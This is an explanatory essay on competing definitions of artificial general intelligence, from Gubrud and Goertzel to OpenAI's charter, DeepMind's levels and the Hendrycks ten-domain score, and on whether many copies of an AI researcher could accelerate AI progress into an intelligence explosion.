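# What counts as artificial general intelligence, and whether copies of it could speed up AI research

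## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. Researchers and companies agree on little beyond that rough definition. For a long time the vagueness didn't matter, because no system came close. But when OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company said that AGI may have arrived or may be imminent. That month, Musser wrote in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the field had reached AGI several years earlier by some older definitions, while AI systems still lack essential faculties by others.

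The first question is what a system must be able to do to count as AGI. The second is what happens once an AI can do a skilled AI researcher's work. Its owner could then run many copies of it to improve AI, and the improved AI could do that work better. Some people expect this loop to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Others expect the loop to run short of computing power or ideas well before that.

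### Where the term came from

Two sets of people independently invented the term "artificial general intelligence". The earlier use is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was mostly worried about self-replicating factories and the wars they might cause, and he discusses AI near the end. He used the term for systems that are at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take a human's place in nearly any industrial or military operation. He cared about whether a machine could replace a person in running a mine or planning a battle, not whether it was conscious.

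Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term spread from its second invention, which Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, both AI researchers, were editing a book on attempts to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he told an interviewer in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

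The group wanted a name for the field's original ambition, which most AI researchers had given up for narrower problems. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s got treated as "a nutcase". "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that even a chess program as good as IBM's Deep Blue was "weak", and philosophers used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. The group chose "AGI" as the least bad option for a book title, and didn't specify a test for what would qualify.

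### Breadth and level

Goertzel was never quite happy with the word "general". He pointed out that no real system is good at everything, though some are more general than others, and that a system's generality (breadth) is separate from its intelligence (level). Much of the disagreement about AGI comes from confusing the two.

A pocket calculator performs at a very high level but has almost no breadth. The same is true of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human scientist. By contrast, the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) would attempt nearly any task that could be put into words, but did most of them badly.

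Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that those early language models were already AGI because they were general. He also complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. So two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one cares about breadth and the other about level of ability.

Superintelligence requires both dimensions and a wide margin over humans. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) distinguishes AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human from superintelligence, which he defines as at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. Nobody can measure such a distance, but the distinction is useful because an AI slightly better than the best people at everything would change the world a great deal without being superintelligent in this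 sense.

"Human level" is also ambiguous. Chalmers compares AI with an average human, but the argument about copies depends on a comparison with a skilled AI researcher, who is far better than average at AI research.

### Why one trained mind can become many

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of words, and later stages adjust the weights further using tasks with scored results. Training the largest models takes many thousands of chips running for months.

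Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model. Loading the file onto a second set of chips allows a second model to run with everything the first one learned. In practice, one set of chips usually runs many conversations or tasks at once from the same weights. A copy here means one running instance. The company pays for training once, and each further copy costs only the computing power it uses.

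People cannot be copied this way, and writers on AI saw the implications long before such models existed. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) observed that training a very intelligent machine would be very expensive but training the next one would be very cheap, because one machine can pass the contents of its memory to another. Gubrud similarly wrote in 1997 that a machine and its software can be copied "without a 20-year educational process".

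The copies start out identical and afterwards differ only in what their users have told them and what they have done. They therefore share mistakes and blind spots as well as skills, so ten thousand copies of one good researcher are less varied than ten thousand different good researchers. How much that matters depends on how research works.

### Compute, and getting more out of it

People in the field call calculation "compute" and classify it by use. Training compute makes a model. Inference compute runs a finished model, so copies of a model run on it. Experiment compute tests research ideas, for instance by training small models in two ways and seeing which comes out better. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses "training compute" to mean only the compute for the final training run, not for the experiments before it.

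Those experiments are a substantial part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final runs of released models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the share was about 12% and 23%. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time, so the split in actual computation is probably less lopsided. Even so, most of the money spent on a new model seems to go on working out how to make it.

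Running models is expensive as well. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on inference. Spending has grown fast since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026. All these uses compete for the same chips, so a chip that is running an AI researcher can't test that researcher's idea at the same time.

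Software progress means better algorithms, data and methods, which give more capability from the same compute. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) counts as software everything that improves AI other than compute, including enhancements made after the main training and better ways of using compute while a model runs.

Researchers measure the combined effect of software and chips with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it trains another with 400 units, using improved methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result. The new model has 400 × 3 = 1,200 units of effective compute, 12 times as much as the first. A factor of 4 comes from more chips and a factor of 3 from better software.

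The factor of 3 matches an Epoch estimate, cited in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text had been falling about threefold a year. That estimate describes the years before mid-2025, not the current rate. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold rise in effective compute has produced one jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, such a jump takes a little under three years. With software progress alone, at threefold a year, it takes more than six. For AI to advance rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, software progress would have to become much faster than it was in the years before mid-2025.

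The measure is somewhat too simple, because a single multiplier cannot capture how improvements differ. Some help large models and do little for small ones, and some give a model abilities that no amount of compute would have produced with the older methods.

### Good's argument

The idea that AI could improve itself explosively goes back to the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a report of 1959 in which he already imagined putting a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to work on designing a better one. The famous version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Set out in steps, it runs:

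1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine will be able to design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines will be better designers in their turn, and so on.
5. So there will be an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

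Good compressed most of this into two sentences and left the fourth step more or less implicit. Chalmers fills it in by arguing that if people designed the first machine, and it is better than people at designing machines, then it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

That gives a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, but the gains could be too small or too slow for an explosion. If the second machine improves on the first by 10 points on some scale, the third improves on the second by 5, and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. Or the gains might stay the same size while each takes twice as long to find as the last. The argument therefore needs a further premise about how large the steps are and how quickly they come. Chalmers's premise is that AI beyond the human level will soon lead to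 AI far beyond it, unless a disaster or deliberate decision stops the process. By "soon" he means within decades. He notes that the argument also treats intelligence as a real property, which one system can have more of than another.

Good expected the machine by 2000. He was wrong about the date, which leaves the rest of the argument where it was.

### The version with many copies

The first step in Good's argument is a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything. The modern version starts with an AI about as good as a skilled human researcher, and the initial speedup comes from running many copies of it.

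Solomonoff worked out an early form of this. He put the people responsible for advancing computer science at several thousand at most, and supposed that ten years or so after the first human-level machine there would be ten thousand duplicates of it. Write *c* for the size of the research community, human and artificial together, starting at 1. Write *x* for the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* for the rate of spending on artificial researchers. His two equations are

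d*c*/d*t* = *R x*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*,

where the constant *A* makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the community stays at its original size. In words: cheaper computing buys more researchers, and more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. The solution goes to infinity at a finite date, about 11 years after the start on one of his assumptions about spending. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He took it as a sign that the equations would fail somewhere along the way, and thought a hundredfold growth in the research community likely within those years.

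The argument depends mostly on the second equation, which assumes that twice as many researchers make progress exactly twice as fast, regardless of how many there already are or how much they have discovered. Most research managers would probably guess that this is too optimistic, but Solomonoff suspected it was too cautious, because the parts of one large machine could share their thoughts in full, while human scientists have to talk.

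His loop relied on cheaper hardware. The one that gets the most attention now relies on better software, because software work is entirely virtual and the wait between rounds is short. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, compared with years to build a chip factory. They define a software intelligence explosion as fast, accelerating AI progress that comes from software improvements, with no growth in hardware. Better software can drive the loop by making each AI researcher more capable or by reducing the computing power each one needs, so that the same chips can run more of them.

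The argument then rests on six premises. Most of them are open to some kind of test.

1. A company trains an AI that can do the work of its skilled AI researchers. (Testable: give it real research projects and compare the results with what people produce.)
2. The company can run enough copies to do far more work than its human staff. (This is mostly arithmetic, from the number of chips and what each copy uses.)
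3. Many copies working at once get much more research done than a few. (Testable in part, from how research output has changed as human teams grew and from trials with groups of AI agents.)
4. The extra effort produces software progress even if experiment compute does not grow. (Testable in part, by changing how much compute researchers get and by looking at past records.)
5. Each round of progress improves or multiplies the AI researchers by enough to make the next round at least as fast, although the easy discoveries have gone. (Past data on research effort and efficiency bear on this, but only by extrapolation.)
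6. The process goes on long enough to reach superintelligence. (Nobody can test this in advance. There are only estimates of how much room for improvement is left.)

None of the six premises mentions general intelligence. An AI that was excellent at AI research but very bad at most other jobs could satisfy the first premise, yet it would fail any definition of AGI that requires breadth. A system could also pass for AGI on a broad set of short tests but be useless as a researcher because it can't stay on track during a project that lasts for months. Whether a model is AGI and whether copies of it could speed up AI research are therefore separate questions, and how much they differ depends on the definition of AGI.

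## OpenAI's definition: better than humans at most economically valuable work

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter commits OpenAI to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but contains no procedure for deciding whether a system qualifies. The definition becomes much less concrete when someone tries to apply it, although it looks more concrete than "human-level ability" because wages and invoices provide a record of paid work.

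### What each phrase would require

"Highly autonomous" could refer to how long a system works before a person has to step in, how many projects it finishes without help, or whether it chooses its own goals. An AI that spends a week writing a program to someone else's specification does well on the first two measures and fails the third. Most employees don't choose their own goals either, so it would be strange to require that of an AI. It is harder to decide how much supervision to allow, because "highly" sets no threshold. If an AI produced everything that a hundred people used to produce, and ten people checked it, the AI would be doing most of the work, but it isn't obvious that it would be highly autonomous.

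Because the definition uses the plural "systems", a thousand specialised programs, each excellent at one occupation, might together satisfy its wording even though none of them is general.

Testing whether AI can "outperform humans" requires choosing which humans to compare it with. The median worker in an occupation, an experienced professional and the best person in the world set very different standards. The test also requires deciding how to weigh quality against speed and cost. Suppose an AI drafts a contract in a minute for a dollar and makes a serious mistake in one contract out of 50, while a lawyer takes a day and makes a serious mistake in one out of 200. Which of them performs better depends on how much a mistake costs. The lawyer may also be using AI, in which case the AI has to outperform a lawyer with an AI assistant.

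"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because it doesn't specify how to measure "most". In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 have hands-on jobs paying $40,000 a year and 40 have computer jobs paying $90,000. An AI that outperforms people only in the computer jobs, but in all of them, covers 40% of jobs and 60% of wages ($3.6 million out of $6 million). It meets the definition if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by jobs. Counting tasks could give a third figure, since a job such as nursing includes both lifting patients and filling in records.

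The charter doesn't exclude physical work, though people often assume it does. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as performing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as or better than a human. That version is easier to satisfy because it leaves out physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, and because it requires AI only to match humans, not outperform them.

Whether AI meets this definition also depends on the date of the job list. As AI takes over a task, the price of that task tends to fall, and people move to work that AI does badly. If the list always contains the jobs people currently hold, AI could keep improving and never meet the definition. Fixing the list at one date avoids this problem, but then new kinds of work never count. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes a threshold common in forecasting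 that uses a fixed list. AI must be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers have adopted it.

Whichever list someone uses, AI researchers are too small a part of the workforce for their work to affect the verdict much.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised both definitions in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argued that "smarter" doesn't specify smarter than which humans, at what, or with which tools. She also argued that "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so it gives little weight to care or ethical judgement. In April 2026, OpenAI's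 chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI.

### When the word had legal force

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether AGI had arrived. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the public statements that followed. OpenAI later said that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. VentureBeat, which reported this, quoted a definition of AGI almost identical to the charter's.

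So OpenAI could cut off Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in it, by declaring that it had built AGI. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare this too early.

The two companies reportedly agreed on a more specific definition in 2023. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave investors. Under the unpublished agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This is a very odd measure of intelligence, because a narrow product could pass if it sold extremely well, and a brilliant system could fail if competitors pushed its price down to cost. The definition makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until the technology could generate the profits OpenAI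 owed them.

OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement that October. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. The announcement didn't give the criteria that the panel would apply. A good deal still depended on the verdict:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, lasted until AGI.
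- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, so a declaration of AGI could no longer end all of its access.

In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. They changed the deal two months later, and Microsoft's announcement (2026) doesn't mention AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

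Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. Aguilera Briones is more careful, pointing out that the public documents don't explain why the companies made the change or whether the panel still has a role. The documents do establish that the payments and the licence now run to fixed dates, which no panel needs to verify.

### The claims of September 2026

In *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), a conversation from that April, OpenAI's president said the company had a formal definition of AGI but that everyone had their own intuitions about it. In his own view, OpenAI was about 80% of the way to AGI.

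OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Brockman closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He was less definite in the rest of the briefing, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When someone asked if this was a formal declaration of AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but added "I think we're there", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

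Journalists disagreed about how official this was. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company considered Astra the likely start of AGI, and quoted the charter's definition. Horne (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI and that the view was Brockman's own. Brockman's answers at the briefing fit Horne's account better.

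A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so Huang was not impartial. Information Age reported that Altman had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

The critics did not share a definition either. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Such failures would be evidence against a claim that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities, but they would matter little under the charter, which only requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Very little of that work consists of things eight-year-olds do. Johnson did not accept that Astra was AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge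 it against.

Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies' claims, replied to Huang by citing a test he had proposed with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The test has ten very different tasks, and the two wrote that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. This test at least has a pass mark, but it isn't OpenAI's and isn't directly connected to the labour market.

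On September 10 the AGI Society, a research association, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Astra had results on several proposed components of general intelligence, including a nearly perfect score in one setup of ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. Nobody had directly evaluated it on other components.

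The comparison also raised a problem with the plural "systems" in the charter's definition. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with the combined work of several systems, but under the charter's wording a group of systems might well qualify as AGI together.

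None of this settles whether Astra meets the charter's definition. The most relevant evidence would be a comparison with people across a wide range of paid work. The newsletter techtrenches.dev pointed out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. It also conceded that a high score wouldn't have proved AGI and that the omission doesn't disprove it. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that the public evidence showed a major advance in computer use and independent work, but not superiority at most economically valuable work. It also notes that "the AGI era" is harder to refute than "Astra is AGI", because an era can begin before any system has passed a test. That seems right, and it makes Brockman's closing line more a prediction about how people will look back on 2026 than a claim about a model.

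### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones, a researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, proposes a procedure for judging claims like these. It rates a definition of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria, to find out whether independent judges could use the definition to reach a verdict. It doesn't decide whether a system is AGI. The table compares the charter's definition with a looser one, AI that beats humans at "most cognitive tasks", which Aguilera Briones calls performance superiority.

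| Criterion | Beats humans at most cognitive tasks | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|
| Could competent judges agree on a test and its result? | Partial: easy to measure, but only after someone picks the tasks | Partial: measurable in principle, at enormous effort |
| Does it require breadth across fields fixed in advance? | Low: the claimant can choose favourable tasks | Partial: paid work is broad, but someone still selects the occupations |
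| Is it explicit about autonomy? | Low: it doesn't mention autonomy | Partial: doing a worker's job implies some autonomy |
| Is the standard of comparison precise? | Low: "human" could mean anyone | Partial: it means workers in an occupation, with quality, cost and supervision left open |
| Does the rule keep its meaning over time? | Low: the task set can change after the results are in | Partial: jobs change slowly, but no rule covers updating the list |

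The charter scores higher on four of the five criteria and ties on the fifth. It explicitly requires autonomy, in the words "highly autonomous", but doesn't specify how much is enough. Its autonomy score therefore needs a different explanation from Aguilera Briones's, which is that the requirement is implied but unstated.

A sixth part of the procedure, which is not scored, records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone outside can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. OpenAI wrote the charter, and Aguilera Briones notes that the authority to revise it is internal and undisclosed. Until October 2025, OpenAI also decided alone whether it had reached AGI under its deal with Microsoft, even though it had an interest in the outcome.

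Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the performance definition could support the claim on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The economic definition left the claim undecided, because deciding it would have required evidence that AI could replace workers broadly.

The scores reflect only the judgement of Aguilera Briones, who chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring, and who acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same scores. The criteria are also based on the assumption that a definition should settle public disputes. Someone who wanted early warning of danger might reasonably prefer a rougher definition, even if it sometimes led to false alarms.

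### The case for measuring work

The main argument for OpenAI's approach is that it measures what society cares about. If AI can do most paid work better than people can, the consequences for wages, employment and power will be huge, whether or not the AI thinks like a person. Gubrud's 1997 definition was similarly practical, focusing on taking a human's place in industry and war. The results of work can also be observed, as when a firm hands its accounts to an AI and finds out whether the books balance. The firm needs the AI to do the whole job, including the dull and awkward parts that a test-writer might leave out.

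The standard reply, which Aguilera Briones also reports, is that economic value isn't a cognitive property. A machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's thinking, and it can match human thinking in areas where nobody gets paid. This is a good reason not to treat the charter as a definition of intelligence, but a much weaker objection to using it to track AI's effect on the economy.

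Licensing laws, habit and distrust can keep a capable AI out of a job for years, so employment records may lag well behind what AI can do. Trials that compare AI directly with workers would show this sooner, but the choice of occupations, workers and amount of supervision could decide the result.

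## Definitions by cognitive ability: DeepMind's levels and the ten-domain score

Most jobs require many abilities, so a test based on paid work shows whether an AI can do a job but not which ability it lacks when it fails. Some researchers therefore define AGI by cognitive abilities instead. Google DeepMind sorts AI systems into levels of performance and has listed the mental abilities that tests should cover. A group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gives each system a score from 0% to 100%. Under both approaches, a system can be partway to AGI.

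### DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. The eight authors, all at Google DeepMind, include Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel two decades earlier. They argue that a definition should:

- measure what a system can do, whether or not it is conscious or resembles a brain;
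- consider both breadth and level of performance;
- cover mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, without requiring physical ones;
- count what a system could do, even if nobody has put it to work;
- use tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score;
- mark stages on the way to AGI, instead of a single finish line.

DeepMind's grid has a row for each level of performance and separate columns for narrow and general systems. DeepMind placed the example systems in 2023, and the placements are approximate.

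| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Websites that pass small tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
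| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. This is a much harder standard than comparing it with all adults. For example, a program that translates badly from Finnish into Japanese still does better than nearly everyone, because hardly anyone knows both languages, but it may do worse than most people who can translate between them.

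A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that systems from about 2024 ranked no higher on this scale.

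The competing definitions of AGI fall at different levels of the grid. Agüera y Arcas, who argues that early language models were already AGI, uses the term for level 1. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closest to level 4, and most older definitions fit level 2.

A model's level is hard to determine because Morris and colleagues didn't propose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They also declined to say what share of the tasks a system must pass, except that it would probably be very high but below 100%. A rating is therefore easier to refute than to establish, since refuting it takes only some tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, while establishing it takes a broad benchmark that the paper only outlines. The grid is also much coarser on breadth than on performance. A system that is excellent at half of all cognitive tasks and useless at the other half doesn't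 clearly belong in either column.

The charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", but the grid leaves autonomy out. Morris and colleagues put it on a separate scale, which runs from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but a company could build a level 4 system and still have a person approve each step.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

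DeepMind returned to the missing tests in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten faculties that a general system should have. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

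They propose a procedure with three stages:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system beats.

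The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score. A system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. This is stricter than the 2023 grid, which required a given level on only *most* tasks. It is more lenient in another way, because it compares systems with ordinary adults who finished school rather than with people skilled at the task.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three invented systems and give no results for real ones. They found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, though good tests exist for some other faculties.

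### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) did score real models, using a different list of abilities. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, the critic who later disputed Huang's claim about Astra, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in the theory of human intelligence that the score is based on.

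That theory is called the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It comes from about a century of studies in which psychologists gave people many mental tests and looked at which scores were correlated. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on another, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a list, at the bottom and broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning, in the middle. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top and represents the tendency of people who do well on any one kind of test to do well on the others. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this scheme, at least implicitly.

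Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each and divided each domain's points among narrower abilities. The points for on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, consist of 2 for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. In the classic test used for adaptation, a person sorts cards by a hidden rule and learns only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 scored 7 in this domain, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation.

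| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
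| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The obvious gap is long-term memory storage, on which both models scored zero. In the sample questions, the system has to recall an address from earlier in the day, describe the plot of a film from last weekend, or format a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week. GPT-5 also got none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts. One sample question for that skill is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one.

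The definition behind these scores describes tasks and gives examples instead of setting a fixed exam, so anyone can test a model by hand with the best questions available. Hendrycks and colleagues think this makes the definition last longer than a fixed set of questions, which companies can train on. They accept that two graders could therefore reach different totals.

A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, which is more than a college degree requires, so 57% does not mean 57% of an ordinary person's intelligence. Burnell and colleagues list this score among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, nobody knows what a typical graduate would score.

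In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but there is no published score for a 2026 model to compare with that forecast.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July provides some more recent evidence on the largest gap. It describes a test of whether models improve with experience when they play a complicated board game repeatedly. Epoch AI had seen little evidence that they did. This suggests that models were still weak at learning from experience in mid-2026, although playing a board game is not the same task as remembering an address, and Astra came out two months later.

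Profiles can also change quickly. That same summer, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described a model that had done another model's later training by itself but could solve fewer than one in ten simple games that most people could beat. By September, Astra had scored nearly perfectly on the same set of games in one setup.

### Why one critic gets 24%

Adding up the ten domain scores lets a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a system isn't general if it fails completely in long-term memory, however good it is at mathematics. The paper proposes an average that penalises weak domains.

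If a system scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, its ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 50. The geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which gives 30. The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals and inverts the result, which gives 18. All three means would be 50 if the system scored 50 in both domains, so the geometric and harmonic means are lower here only because the scores are uneven.

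All three belong to one family, the power means. For ten domain scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

The arithmetic mean has *p* = 1, the harmonic mean has *p* = −1, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. The lower *p* is, the more a weak domain reduces the result.

GPT-5's scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. They add up to 5.7, so the arithmetic mean is 57%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and the zero for memory storage makes that product zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with one millionth. The product is then about 0.0000000073, and its tenth root is 0.15, or 15%. The same substitution gives the following results.

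| *p* | Mean | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 57% |
| 0.5 | In between | 49% |
| 0 | Geometric | 15% |
| −0.5 | In between | 0.01% |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.001% |

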